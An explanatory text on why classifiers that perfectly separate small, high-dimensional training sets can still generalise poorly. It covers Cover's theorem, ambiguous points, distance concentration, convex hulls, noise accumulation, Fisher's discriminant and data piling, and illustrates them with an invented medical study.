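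If there is no signal, V is as often negative as positive, the best choice is t = 0, and the formula reduces to the contribution of one half of the bell curve to the average of Z². This is 1/2, which corresponds to Cover's two examples per feature. If there is a signal, V is mostly positive. A negative t then makes tV − Z negative more often, and negative values count as zero, so the threshold falls. It approaches zero as the signal grows without limit.

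Unequal classes also lower the threshold. If 90 per cent of the labels are of one kind and there is no signal, the threshold is 0.255, so random labels remain separable until there are about four examples per feature. Candès and Sur checked this by simulating 50 data sets of 4,000 examples for each setting. Logistic regression had a finite solution in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28.

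Version B of the invented study, with its two Gaussian clouds, doesn't quite match these assumptions. But the proof needs Gaussian features only in the directions without signal, so we can use the same formula with a V of mean 2 and variance 1. The threshold is then about 0.05, or about 20 patients per feature. With 1,000 features, version B would remain separable up to roughly 20,000 patients, and version A up to about 2,000. A laboratory with 10,000 patients could therefore tell the two versions apart by checking for a separating hyperplane, but the check is useless with 50 patients because both versions would be separable.

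Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, describe two causes of separation. More features give the hyperplane more freedom, and a stronger signal makes the labels follow an underlying hyperplane more closely. For Gaussian features, they prove that logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to the signal strength times d before it can be expected to have a finite solution. Gaussian features are the favourable case. With some other distributions the required number can grow exponentially with the signal strength, so the exact thresholds above shouldn't be applied to real data. They also note that a strong signal makes the best direction for the weights easier to find, even while the fitted probabilities become overconfident, so a separable data set can still produce a good classifier when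 its probabilities are unreliable.

### From "separable" to "simple"

The inference from a perfect training score to an easy problem can be set out like this:

1. A hyperplane classifies every training example correctly.
2. If the labels were random, or the true boundary were intricate, a hyperplane would probably have made mistakes on the training set.
3. So the true boundary is probably close to a hyperplane.
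4. A problem with such a boundary is simple.
5. So the problem is probably simple.

A computer can check directly whether a hyperplane separates the classes, so the result is rarely in doubt. The mistake is to assume that a hyperplane would have misclassified some examples if the features were unrelated to the labels. When there are at least as many features as examples, and the points are in general position, some hyperplane separates the classes for every possible labelling.

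How much evidence a perfect separation provides depends on the number of examples and features. Suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that the labels are random and that a hyperplane through the origin truly divides the classes. With 20 examples and five features, only about 1 per cent of random labellings are separable, so a perfect separation shifts the odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of the hyperplane. With ten examples and five features, it shifts them to 2 to 1. In the study with 50 patients and 1,000 features, it leaves them at 1 to 1.

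Even the 100 to 1 figure applies only against random labels. An orderly but intricate problem may be harder to rule out, because a sample can miss the places where its boundary bends, as the six squares of the chessboard did. A flat boundary also implies a simple problem only if "simple" refers to the boundary's shape, since a hyperplane in 1,000 dimensions still has 1,000 weights to estimate.

### Duin's objection

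Cover's theorem can also lead people to the opposite mistake of avoiding spaces with at least as many features as training examples. Duin writes on 37steps that for 25 years he taught the theorem to hundreds of students as a warning against such spaces. If the training set is no larger than the number of features, a hyperplane can separate it even with random labels, so there is no reason to expect the hyperplane to work on new cases. The theorem also inspired a rule of thumb that the number of features should be at most half the number of examples.

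Duin came to think that the lesson was wrong and stopped teaching it. Support vector machines and neural networks were giving good results on problems that broke the rule. He still accepts the mathematics but objects that the labels in real problems are not random. People choose a problem and its features because they have reason to believe the features are relevant, and similar objects tend to belong to the same class. Another page on 37steps calls this second assumption the compactness hypothesis and says that classifier designers take it for granted. *Classifiers in almost empty spaces* (Duin, 2000) had already argued that newer methods could produce reliable classifiers from very small samples.

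In the 1964 report, Cover calculates how often a new point can receive either label, and states that the calculation doesn't consider "bunching according to category" or training methods that place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Duin found much the same considerations missing.

Duin makes the same complaint about Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which bounds a classifier's error using the largest number of points that it can separate under every labelling. He says the theory assumes that all labellings are equally probable. That isn't quite right, because the bounds hold for any source of data. They therefore have to cover random labels too, which makes them very pessimistic for problems with real structure. Duin's practical point, that the bounds require far more examples than people turn out to need, doesn't depend on this detail.

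The objection is convincing as a defence of classifiers, but it doesn't make separability any more informative. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, added a version of the compactness idea to Cover's count. They grouped points into pairs of similar objects and counted only the labellings that give both members of a pair the same label. This makes separation harder. With single points, half of the labellings are separable when there are two points per feature. With moderately similar pairs (a cosine of 0.6 between the two members), half of the allowed labellings are separable at about 1.26 pairs per feature. They confirmed their formulas by training linear classifiers in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. But if there are at least two features per pair, a hyperplane can still separate every allowed labelling. With 1,000 features,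 up to 500 pairs would be separable even if each pair's label were chosen by a coin toss.

Duin's assumptions may hold better in some studies than in others. They are plausible for a few measurements that a doctor has picked for a reason. Much less prior knowledge goes into a program that extracts thousands of features from a recording, so a researcher can't just assume that similar recordings come from patients with the same diagnosis.

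In version B, however, following the old rule of thumb can make predictions worse. With 50 patients, it allows 25 features. If the difference between the classes is spread evenly over all 1,000 features and the researcher picks 25 without looking at the labels, the class centres are only 0.63 standard deviations apart in the reduced space. Even the best possible classifier would then misclassify about 38 per cent of new patients. The rule of thumb forbids using all 1,000 features, but a classifier that used them all and simply assigned each new patient to the nearer of the two class averages, computed from the same 50 patients, would misclassify only about 21 per cent.

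## What the training examples leave undecided about new points

When many hyperplanes separate the same training set, some of them may classify a new patient as ill and others as healthy. The training examples then don't determine how to classify the patient, so the result depends on which hyperplane the program happens to pick. With 50 training patients and 1,000 features, this happens with practically every new patient.

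### Ambiguous points

In the 1964 report, Cover discusses the common belief that a linear classifier trained on a "large number" of examples responds unambiguously to new cases. He defines a new point as *ambiguous* if two hyperplanes that both separate the training set give it opposite labels.

The proof of the counting theorem already contains what we need to work out how often this happens. A new point is ambiguous exactly when a separating hyperplane can pass through it. For hyperplanes through the origin, C(n,d−1) of the C(n,d) separable labellings allow this. If all the separable labellings are equally likely, the probability that the new point is ambiguous is therefore

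C(n,d−1) / C(n,d).

We can check the formula by drawing the case of two features and ten examples. The examples correspond to ten lines that cut the plane of weight vectors into 20 sectors, and all the weight vectors within a sector give the examples the same labels. A new point adds an eleventh line, which passes through two of the sectors. Weight vectors on opposite sides of this line give the new point different labels, so its label is undecided in those two sectors and settled in the other 18. The probability that the examples leave the new point undecided is therefore 2/20, or 10 per cent. With two features and n examples, it is 1/n.

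C(n,d) is twice the sum of the first d entries in a row of Pascal's triangle, and C(n,d−1) leaves out the last of those entries. With many features and n smaller than 2d, the sum includes the large entries in the middle of the row, so leaving one out makes almost no difference and the ratio is close to 1. When n is larger than 2d, the sum stops before the middle, and its last entries grow by a factor of about n/d − 1 at each step. Leaving out the last entry then shrinks the sum by about the same factor. In the limit of large d, as Häberle and Bölcskei restate Cover's result, the probability is 1 if n is at most 2d and 1/(n/d − 1) if n is larger.

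A classifier with 1,000 weights therefore needs about 11,000 examples to reduce the share of ambiguous points to 10 per cent. The table compares this share with the chance that random labels are separable.

| Examples, for 1,000 weights | Random labels separable | New points ambiguous, if the training set is separable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 96% |
| 3,000 | practically 0% | 50% |
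| 5,000 | practically 0% | 25% |
| 11,000 | practically 0% | 10% |
| 101,000 | practically 0% | 1% |

Cover points out that ambiguity is still common when there are far too many examples for random labels to be separable. With 3,000 patients, a perfect separation would be strong evidence that the labels aren't random, but half of new patients could still receive either label.

If the true boundary is a hyperplane and the labels contain no errors, the true hyperplane is one of those that separate the training set. All the separating hyperplanes give an unambiguous point the same label, so that label must be correct. So if 10 per cent of new points are ambiguous, no separating hyperplane can misclassify more than 10 per cent of new points.

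This guarantee fails when the true boundary isn't a hyperplane. On the chessboard, the three white squares in the sample were (6,5), (8,3) and (7,8). The square (7,5) lies inside the triangle they form, so it is unambiguous, and every line that separates the six sampled squares classifies it as white. That classification is wrong, because the square's two numbers add up to 12, which makes it black.

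A rule can still classify ambiguous points better than chance. In both versions of the invented study, every new patient is ambiguous, because a hyperplane can separate 51 patients however they are labelled. In version A, where a coin toss decides the labels, no rule gets more than half of the new patients right on average. In version B, assigning each patient to the nearer class average gets about 79 per cent right. Separating the training set leaves the same choices open in both versions, but in version B the class averages give a good reason to prefer some hyperplanes to others.

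Cover deliberately leaves such reasons out of his calculation, so his percentages show how much the separation requirement determines by itself. The rest has to come from assumptions about the data, and a program will classify an ambiguous patient whether or not its assumptions are right.

There can also be less ambiguity than the number of features suggests. Häberle and Bölcskei show that if all the data lie in a flat subspace, the dimension of that subspace replaces d in the formula. If 1,000 features are all weighted sums of the same five quantities, and the 50 examples happen to be separable, only about 8 per cent of new points would be ambiguous, whereas using d = 1,000 would imply that all of them are.

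### Why no training example is close

A program could try to settle an ambiguous case by looking at similar patients. This works if the training set contains some, but they become scarce as the number of features grows. Bandeira and colleagues credit the mathematician Richard Bellman with naming this problem the *curse of dimensionality*, which refers to the exponential growth of volume as dimensions are added.

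Fifty patients leave almost all of such a space empty, so even the one most similar to a new patient may be far away. Suppose that patients are spread evenly over the range of every feature. With one feature, a box around the new patient has to span 2 per cent of the range before we can expect it to contain one of the 50 patients in the training set. With ten features, the box has to span 68 per cent of the range of each. With 1,000 features, it has to span 99.6 per cent, so a patient inside it could differ from the new one in almost any way.

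Distances show the same thing. In version B, the squared distance between two patients from the same class averages 2,000, so they are typically about 44.7 units apart. Some features add more than average to the squared distance and others less, but over 1,000 features these deviations mostly cancel, and the distance typically differs from 44.7 by only about 1. Fifty such patients form 1,225 pairs, nearly all of them between 42 and 48 units apart.

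In *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005) studied what happens when the number of features, d, grows while the number of examples stays fixed. Any two examples end up about √(2d) apart, and the lines joining them to the centre of the distribution are almost at right angles. Three examples therefore form a nearly equilateral triangle, four form a nearly regular tetrahedron, and fifty form a nearly regular simplex, the equivalent shape in 49 dimensions. The remaining randomness is almost entirely in the direction the shape points.

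To illustrate this, they drew ten random samples of three points, with each sample forming a triangle. In two dimensions, the triangles had no particular shape. In 20 dimensions they were roughly equilateral, and in 20,000 they were almost exactly equilateral. The original proof assumed that the features were nearly independent, which measurements of real patients rarely are. *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions* (Ahn, Marron and colleagues, 2007) later obtained an equivalent result without such a strong assumption.

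The nearest-neighbour rule does so badly in version B because the distances between points are nearly equal. Whether a classifier can still work in these conditions depends on how the difference between the classes grows as we add features. Hall and colleagues show that the classes stay distinguishable if the squared distance between their averages grows in proportion to the number of features. If only a fixed number of features differ between the classes, the noise from the others eventually overwhelms any conventional classifier, which then assigns new cases without regard to their true class. When we add pure noise features to version B and keep the class centres 4 units apart, the error of the nearest-average rule rises from 21 per cent with 1,000 features to 39 per cent with 10,000 and 46 per cent with 100,000.

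### How general is the distance problem?

In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues gave a general condition for distances to become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows and the number of data points stays fixed. The condition is that the variation in the distance from a query point to a random data point, relative to the average distance, shrinks to zero. The farthest data point is then hardly farther away than the nearest.

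They also measured how quickly this happens, using a million random points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest one. In ten dimensions it was only about ten times as far, and in 20 dimensions only four times. Medical training sets usually have fewer than a million points and more than 20 features.

The result is about ratios. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* stresses that the gap between the nearest and farthest points grows more slowly than the distance to the nearest point, but need not approach zero. If we add features to version B, for example, the typical deviation stays at about 1 while the average distance keeps growing. A precise measuring instrument could still identify the nearest patient, but being nearest by such a small relative amount is weak evidence of having the same illness.

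Correlation between features doesn't necessarily preserve the contrast between near and far points. In one of the simulations by Beyer and colleagues, every feature was correlated with every other, and the distances behaved almost exactly as they did for independent features. In another, two underlying quantities determined all the features, and the contrast was as strong with 100 features as in two dimensions. Correlation therefore helps only if it reflects a small number of underlying quantities.

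Tight clusters in the data also help if a new case falls inside one of them, because the members of that cluster are then much closer to it than anything else. Beyer and colleagues call this the perfectly realised classification problem. But if the new case falls outside every cluster, choosing the nearest cluster is as unreliable as choosing the nearest point was before.

A test on real images gave a less extreme result than the random points. It used about 13,500 images, each described by 64 colour features. For 15 per cent of the queries, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance to the nearest image. For the other 85 per cent, the nearest image stood out more clearly. The test did not establish whether a person would also judge the nearest image to be similar to the query.

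Distance concentration is therefore a serious problem for data like version B, where each class is a wide cloud and the clouds overlap in almost every direction, but much less serious when the classes are compact. It also affects a linear classifier less than a nearest-neighbour rule, because a linear classifier combines information from all the examples and doesn't need any one of them to be close to the new point.

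### Outside the convex hull

The *convex hull* of a training set consists of all weighted averages of its examples, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many researchers call a prediction *interpolation* if the new point lies inside the hull and *extrapolation* if it lies outside, and expect extrapolation to be riskier.

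With 50 patients and 1,000 features, interpolation in this sense is practically impossible. The patients' weighted averages span at most 49 dimensions, so the hull has no thickness in the others, and a new patient almost never lies in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for any data set with more features than examples, and calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" in that case.

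Collecting more examples than features doesn't solve the problem either. For points spread evenly over a region, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the examples equals the share of the region that the hull fills. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) lists how many points it takes to fill most of a region when the number of dimensions, d, is large. The threshold is about 2.139ᵈ points for a solid cube and about d to the power of d/2 for a ball. In 100 dimensions, these formulas give roughly 10³³ points for the cube and 10¹⁰⁰ for the ball.

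Chakraborti and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for a broad family of symmetric, single-peaked distributions on a bounded region, the hull fills only a tiny share of the region unless the number of points grows at least exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) brought this geometry to the attention of machine-learning researchers in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They argue that new examples almost never fall inside the hull of any realistic data set with more than 100 dimensions. For the ball, they give a threshold of about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is too low. We can draw roughly that many random points before one of them lies in the hull of the others, but enclosing a typical new point takes far more, so correcting the threshold strengthens their case.

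Their experiments don't depend on that formula. In one, they used a trained neural network to turn each of a million training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 512 features. They then kept only a few of these features, chosen at random. With ten features, 90 per cent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26 per cent did, and with 30, only 1 per cent.

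Having few underlying quantities protects against this less reliably than against distance concentration. Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a single curve that winds through many dimensions. One number fixes each point's position on the curve, yet they still needed exponentially more examples as the number of dimensions grew. When they put the data in a flat four-dimensional subspace instead, adding features made no difference. For the hull, the relevant dimension is therefore that of the smallest flat space containing the data, even if the data occupy only a thin curve within it.

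A scatter plot can hide the fact that a new point lies outside the convex hull of the training examples. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to. A researcher who sees a new patient in the middle of such a plot therefore can't conclude that the training set surrounds that patient.

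### Why leaving the hull need not cause errors

In the example of the two parallel roads, a point beyond the last sampled point on its road lies outside the hull. A line midway between the roads still classifies it correctly, because the class doesn't depend on how far along the road the point is.

The same holds in many dimensions. A new patient lies outside the hull if they are more extreme than every training patient in at least one direction, and with 1,000 features there are so many directions that one always exists. But along any single direction chosen beforehand, the new patient is more extreme than all 50 training patients only 2 times in 51, or about 4 per cent. In version B, only the direction between the class centres matters for the diagnosis. The training patients cover that direction well, so the difficulty is finding it rather than extrapolating along it.

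Balestriero and colleagues similarly observe that image classifiers perform very well even though nearly all new images lie outside the hull of their training images, so extrapolation in this sense is not a sign of poor generalisation.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes part of this in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He found that most test examples lie inside the hull of the training examples in the last hidden layer of typical neural networks, which holds the features the network uses for its final decision. Training may compress the data into fewer directions by that stage, which would explain why the result differs from the one for general-purpose image features.

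The two studies agree, however, that whether a point lies in the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of closeness to the training set were more strongly related to accuracy. This fits the exceptions Beyer and colleagues describe, since closeness is informative when the data form clusters or depend on few underlying quantities. For unstructured data with 1,000 features, nearly all new patients are about equally far from the training set, so closeness can't distinguish risky predictions from safe ones.

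### Missing groups

A small training set can also miss a whole group of patients, and new patients may come from that group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of all cases, a random sample of 50 has a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of its members. A study needs about 300 patients for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and one may not be enough to learn how the group differs.

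Rare groups can add up to a large share of patients. Suppose 20 forms of an illness each make up 1 per cent of cases. A study of 50 cases would miss about 12 of these forms on average, so about 12 per cent of future cases would have a form that was absent from the program's training examples.

These probabilities depend only on the number of examples. The number of features matters because it affects how freely the program can classify the missing group. Suppose one feature measures tremor in the voice and is zero for every patient in the training set. Its weight then has no effect on the training examples, so any weight fits them equally well. But for a new patient with a tremor, a large positive weight and a large negative weight give opposite diagnoses.

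Häberle and Bölcskei prove more generally that if a new point comes from a group that extends in a direction in which the training examples never vary, the point is ambiguous however many training examples there are. Ten thousand more patients without a tremor would still leave the weight undetermined. Regularisation would set it to zero, because a penalty on large weights removes any weight that doesn't improve the fit. The program would then diagnose the patient from the other features, which is sensible if tremor is irrelevant to the illness but a mistake if it is the main symptom.

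### Why blind spots arise and when they matter

Berisha and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a region of feature space may contain no training examples:

- Such cases don't exist. For example, no patient has a certain combination of measurements.
- The cases exist and the sampling was fair, but by bad luck none of them ended up in the sample.
- The way researchers collected the data excluded them.

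A larger sample is less likely to miss a small group by chance, as the calculation for the 1 per cent subgroup shows. It doesn't help if the collection method excludes the group, because the chance of including a member stays at zero. Berisha and colleagues cite a study of digital health applications which found that 71 per cent of the training data came from California, Massachusetts and New York, while 34 US states contributed none. If patients elsewhere differ in ways that affect the diagnosis, more recordings from the same three states won't reveal those differences.

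Berisha and colleagues return to the scientist who tries to detect mild cognitive impairment from two measures of speech. A large part of the square that the two measures span contains no participants. Two classifiers do about equally well on the available data, but in the empty region one classifies most people as impaired and the other classifies them as healthy. The scientist can't tell from the data which to choose, and may discover the mistake only when patients from that region start to use the product.

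Equally accurate classifiers can disagree even without a missing group. Suppose two hospitals each study 50 patients from version B and use the nearest-average rule. Each hospital's rule classifies all 50 of its own patients correctly, and about 79 per cent of new patients. Yet the two rules give different diagnoses to about 30 per cent of new patients, because the noise in the class averages differs between the hospitals.

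A blind spot causes errors only if future cases fall into it and the boundary between classes turns there in a way the training examples don't reveal, rather than continuing in a simple way.

Whether a sample has important gaps also depends on which features are relevant. Berisha and colleagues plot the same participants twice. If only vocabulary matters, the other feature can be ignored and the participants cover the range densely, but if both matter, the same participants leave large gaps. Scientists usually don't know in advance which features matter, so they can't tell from the sample alone whether a gap is dangerous. Adding features in the hope that some will prove useful creates more gaps.

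One way to watch for such cases after release is to check whether new patients resemble those in the training set. But according to Berisha and colleagues, the methods proposed for continuous monitoring need exponentially more data as the number of features grows. The sparsity that creates the blind spots therefore also makes them hard to detect.

Berisha and colleagues give the example of Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. Its training sets ranged from 106 cases of ovarian cancer to 635 of lung cancer. Even if these had been random samples, a subgroup making up 1 per cent of ovarian cancers would have had about a one in three chance of being missing from the training set. For lung cancer, the chance would have been only about 1 in 600. Blind spots could therefore have contributed to the program's faulty recommendations, though there may have been other causes.

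### The same problem in deep networks

A large training set doesn't remove the problem if all its examples come from the same source. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed this for deep neural networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. An ambiguous point is a simple case in which the models are hyperplanes that disagree about a single patient.

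Researchers tested for underspecification by training several copies of the same network on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. In one experiment, the networks looked for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed much more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The researchers found similar behaviour in language processing and in predicting medical risks from health records.

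In these experiments, the ordinary test images couldn't show which network would perform best on the new camera. A larger test set would have measured accuracy on familiar cameras more precisely, but comparing the networks on the new camera required images from that camera.

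## Why simple classifiers fail on new points

A linear classifier has a simple shape, but with 1,000 features it has 1,000 weights to adjust. A circle drawn around one class on a sheet of paper is curved but has only three adjustable numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius.

A classifier with more adjustable quantities fits noise more easily. According to Duin's website 37steps, a classifier's complexity includes its number of features, number of parameters and amount of regularisation, and has to suit the size of the data set. If the complexity is too high, the classifier overfits.

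### The nearest-mean classifier in version B

The nearest-mean classifier assigns a new patient to the class whose average is nearer. It suits version B, the study with two Gaussian clouds, because it only has to estimate the two centres. Yet with 50 patients and 1,000 features, it misclassifies about 21 per cent of new patients, while the lowest possible error rate is 2.3 per cent.

We put the origin at the midpoint between the true centres, so the ill patients are centred at μ and the healthy ones at −μ, each centre at distance m = 2 from the origin. The classifier's weights w are half the difference between the two class averages. Each average comes from n/2 patients, so its random error has variance 2/n in each feature. Half the difference then has a random error with variance 1/n in each feature. So w = μ + e, where the noise e has a squared length of about d/n, because each of the d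 features contributes about 1/n.

A new ill patient has features x = μ + z, where z is the patient's own deviation from the centre. The classifier calls the patient ill if w·x, the weighted sum of the features, is positive. (We can ignore a small error in the position of the midpoint.) On average w·x is about m², since only the part of w that points along μ responds to the illness. Its standard deviation is the length of w, which is √(m² + d/n). The patient's score is therefore negative with probability

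test error ≈ Φ(−m² / √(m² + d/n)),

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z.

Training patients get higher scores because they helped to determine the weights. The vector w contains 1/n of each ill patient's own deviation z, and when the classifier scores that patient, this part contributes z·z/n, or about d/n. For healthy patients the same thing happens with the signs reversed. The average training score is therefore m² + d/n in the right direction, with the same standard deviation as before, so

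training error ≈ Φ(−√(m² + d/n)).

With 50 patients, the formulas give these results:

| Features (d) | d/n | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.00005% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 200 | practically 0% | 39% |

The centres are 4 units apart in every row, so moving down the table only adds noise features. These make the classifier worse but make the training set look easier, because d/n affects the two formulas differently. In the test error, it appears only in the denominator, where it adds variation unrelated to the illness. In the training error, it also raises the average score.

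With 1,000 features, the average training score is 24, of which 4 comes from the difference between the classes and 20 from the patients' own noise. In version A, where a coin toss decides the labels, m is zero and the average training score is still 20. The training error is about 4 in a million, even though the test error is 50 per cent.

The formulas depend only on the ratio d/n, so the number of patients needed for a given test error grows in proportion to the number of features. A hospital would need about 520 patients to bring the test error down to 5 per cent with 1,000 features, and about 5,200 with 10,000 features.

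Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a more general theorem that reduces to the same test-error formula when the classes are the same size. The theorem holds in the limit of many features, but such approximations also work well at ordinary sizes. In a 1998 article on the nearest-mean classifier, Raudys lets the numbers of features and examples grow together and describes the resulting estimates as very simple but very accurate.

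### Accumulated noise and feature selection

Fan and Fan call this effect noise accumulation. The error in any one feature's average is small, but a classifier that uses thousands of features adds up thousands of small errors. When d/n is large, the test error depends mainly on m² divided by √(d/n). If the number of features grows a hundredfold, the squared distance between the centres has to grow tenfold to keep the error constant. If the squared distance grows more slowly than the square root of the number of features, the error tends to 50 per cent. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) also describes how the signal stops growing once a classifier has all the useful features, while the penalty for using all the features keeps growing with the square root of their number.

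The obvious remedy is to discard the useless features. Fan and Fan rank the features by their t-statistics, which compare the difference between the two class averages with its expected random error. They then apply the classifier only to the top-ranked features. They prove that this procedure can find all the useful features if none is too weak and the number of features doesn't grow too fast relative to the number of examples.

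They tested it on simulated data with 4,500 features, of which about 90 differed between the classes, most of them weakly. Each training set had 30 examples per class, and they repeated the simulation 100 times. With all 4,500 features, the average test error was 25 per cent. When their method set the number of features, it kept about 30 on average and the error was 1.5 per cent. In each simulation they also projected the data onto a random direction, and a classifier that used only this projection was wrong 49.9 per cent of the time.

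Feature selection can help if a few features carry most of the class difference, but it can hurt if the difference is spread over many. Without selection, the nearest-mean classifier in version B has a test error of 21 per cent however we distribute the 4 units among the 1,000 features. If ten features carry the whole difference, then with 50 patients the ten largest t-statistics would typically include eight or nine of them, and using only the ten selected features would reduce the error to about 4 per cent. If all 1,000 features share the difference equally, each is so weak that its rank depends mostly on chance, and keeping only the 25 highest-ranked would raise the error to about 40 per cent.

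Fan and Fan also applied their method to gene measurements from three cancer studies. The first used 7,129 genes to tell two types of leukaemia apart. The method kept 11 genes and misclassified one of the 38 training samples and one of the 34 test samples. In a lung cancer study with 12,533 genes, it kept 31 and made no errors on 32 training samples and 7 on 149 test samples. These results suggest that a few genes account for most of the difference between the classes in those two studies.

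The third result, from a prostate cancer study, is much less encouraging. The method kept two of about 12,600 genes. It misclassified 10 of 102 training samples but 9 of 34 test samples, which came from a different experiment. The test set contained 25 tumours and 9 normal samples, so classifying every sample as a tumour would also have produced 9 errors.

### Estimating correlations from too few examples

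The features in version B are uncorrelated within each class, but real measurements are usually correlated, and a classifier can sometimes use those correlations. Suppose one feature responds to an illness but also drifts with the instrument's temperature, and a second feature records only the drift. The second feature can't help detect the illness on its own, but subtracting it from the first removes the drift and leaves a much clearer signal.

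Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method, finds such combinations. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, and if we know Σ and the true averages, no classifier does better. But for 1,000 features Σ contains 500,500 different numbers, and we have to estimate them from 50 patients.

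The estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. After we subtract each class's average, the data from 50 patients vary in only 48 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 952 is zero. A common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, uses only those 48 directions.

In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) studied this version of Fisher's rule on a family of Gaussian problems whose classes are at least a fixed distance apart. They proved that as d/n grows without limit, the highest error in the family tends to one half, which is no better than guessing. Their proof uses a problem with uncorrelated features, where the directions that the pseudo-inverse keeps are random and contain only a small share of the difference between the classes.

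For version B, the share is 48/1,000 of the squared distance, which reduces the separation between the centres from 4 units to about 0.9. Even somebody who knew the true centres would then misclassify at least 33 per cent of new patients. Because the method uses its data to look for correlations that don't exist, its error with estimated averages is about 43 per cent, twice that of the nearest-mean classifier.

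Bickel and Levina compared Fisher's rule with the independence rule, also known as naive Bayes, which estimates each feature's variance but sets every covariance to zero. This is usually wrong, but it leaves only 1,000 variances to estimate. They proved that the highest error of this rule stays below a limit if the logarithm of the number of features is small compared with the number of examples. The limit is

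Φ(−c√K / (1 + K)),

where c is the smallest distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations after allowing for correlations. K describes the strength of the correlations. After scaling every feature to a variance of 1, we divide the variance in the most variable direction by the variance in the least variable one, and K is the largest value of this ratio in the family of problems.

If c is 4, the limit is 2.3 per cent without correlations (K = 1), about 7 per cent for K = 5 and about 24 per cent for K = 30. Bickel and Levina put K at roughly 30 for a well-known leukaemia data set, on which the independence rule did much better than Fisher's rule.

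This guarantee rests on different assumptions from Fan and Fan's result that the independence rule can also do no better than guessing. Bickel and Levina assume that the features come in a known order and that the later ones contribute less and less to the class centres. Their estimates shrink the later averages towards zero, which keeps the total noise small. Fan and Fan use the ordinary averages of all the features, as the nearest-mean classifier does in version B. A researcher who extracts 1,000 features from a recording rarely knows how to put them in the order that Bickel and Levina assume.

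Ignoring correlations can also greatly increase the error. In another of Bickel and Levina's examples, every pair of features has the same correlation. K then grows without limit as features are added, and the independence rule's highest error is 50 per cent. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives a case in which the independence rule has an error of 30.9 per cent and Fisher's rule 6.7 per cent when both use the true averages and covariances.

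Whether to estimate the correlations between features or ignore them depends on how strong they are and how well we can estimate them. Duin (1978), in *On the Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers*, simulated a problem with two features and five training examples per class. When the features were uncorrelated, ignoring correlations gave an error of 20.0 per cent and estimating them gave 20.9 per cent. At a correlation of 0.3 the two methods were about equal. At 0.9, ignoring the correlation gave an error of 15.8 per cent and estimating it gave 2.5 per cent. Duin concluded that the possible size of a correlation matters more than how sure we are that it exists.

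### Data piling

The pseudo-inverse keeps the directions in which training patients vary within their classes. A classifier can instead use only the directions in which they don't. With 50 patients and 1,000 features, there are 952 of these. Projecting the training set onto one of them gives all 25 ill patients one value and all 25 healthy patients another.

In *Distance Weighted Discrimination*, Marron and Todd (2002) noticed that support vector machines, which choose the hyperplane with the largest margin, tend to pile training examples up at the margin when there are many features and few examples. They called this *data piling* and took it as a sign that the method could be improved. They proposed distance weighted discrimination, in which every training example influences the hyperplane.

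Piling makes a classifier look perfect on its training data. In version B, if we choose the piling direction that puts the two piles farthest apart, the ill training patients all lie about 4.8 units on one side of the boundary and the healthy ones 4.8 units on the other, with no variation within either group. New patients don't pile up, and the ill ones are centred only 0.8 units from the boundary with a standard deviation of 1, so about 21 per cent of them fall on the wrong side.

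The training margin of 4.8 units is more than twice the true distance of 2 units from each centre to the best boundary. In version A the margin would be about 4.4 units, even though new patients would be centred exactly on the boundary. With this many features, a wide margin is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the classes.

Piling doesn't always make a classifier much worse than its competitors. With 1,000 features, the piling classifier's error is 21 per cent, nearly the same as the nearest-mean classifier's. The damage is greatest when there are about as many features as examples. With 50 features, only two directions allow piling, and the classifier has to use a combination of them even if the classes hardly differ along them. Its error in version B is about 38 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for the nearest-mean classifier. With 200 features, it has many more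 directions to choose from, and its error is about 11 per cent.

### The peaking phenomenon

If we keep the training set fixed and add features, test error often falls at first and then rises. Researchers call this the *peaking phenomenon*, because accuracy passes through a peak. Many also call it the Hughes phenomenon, after a mathematical analysis in *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers* (Hughes, 1968).

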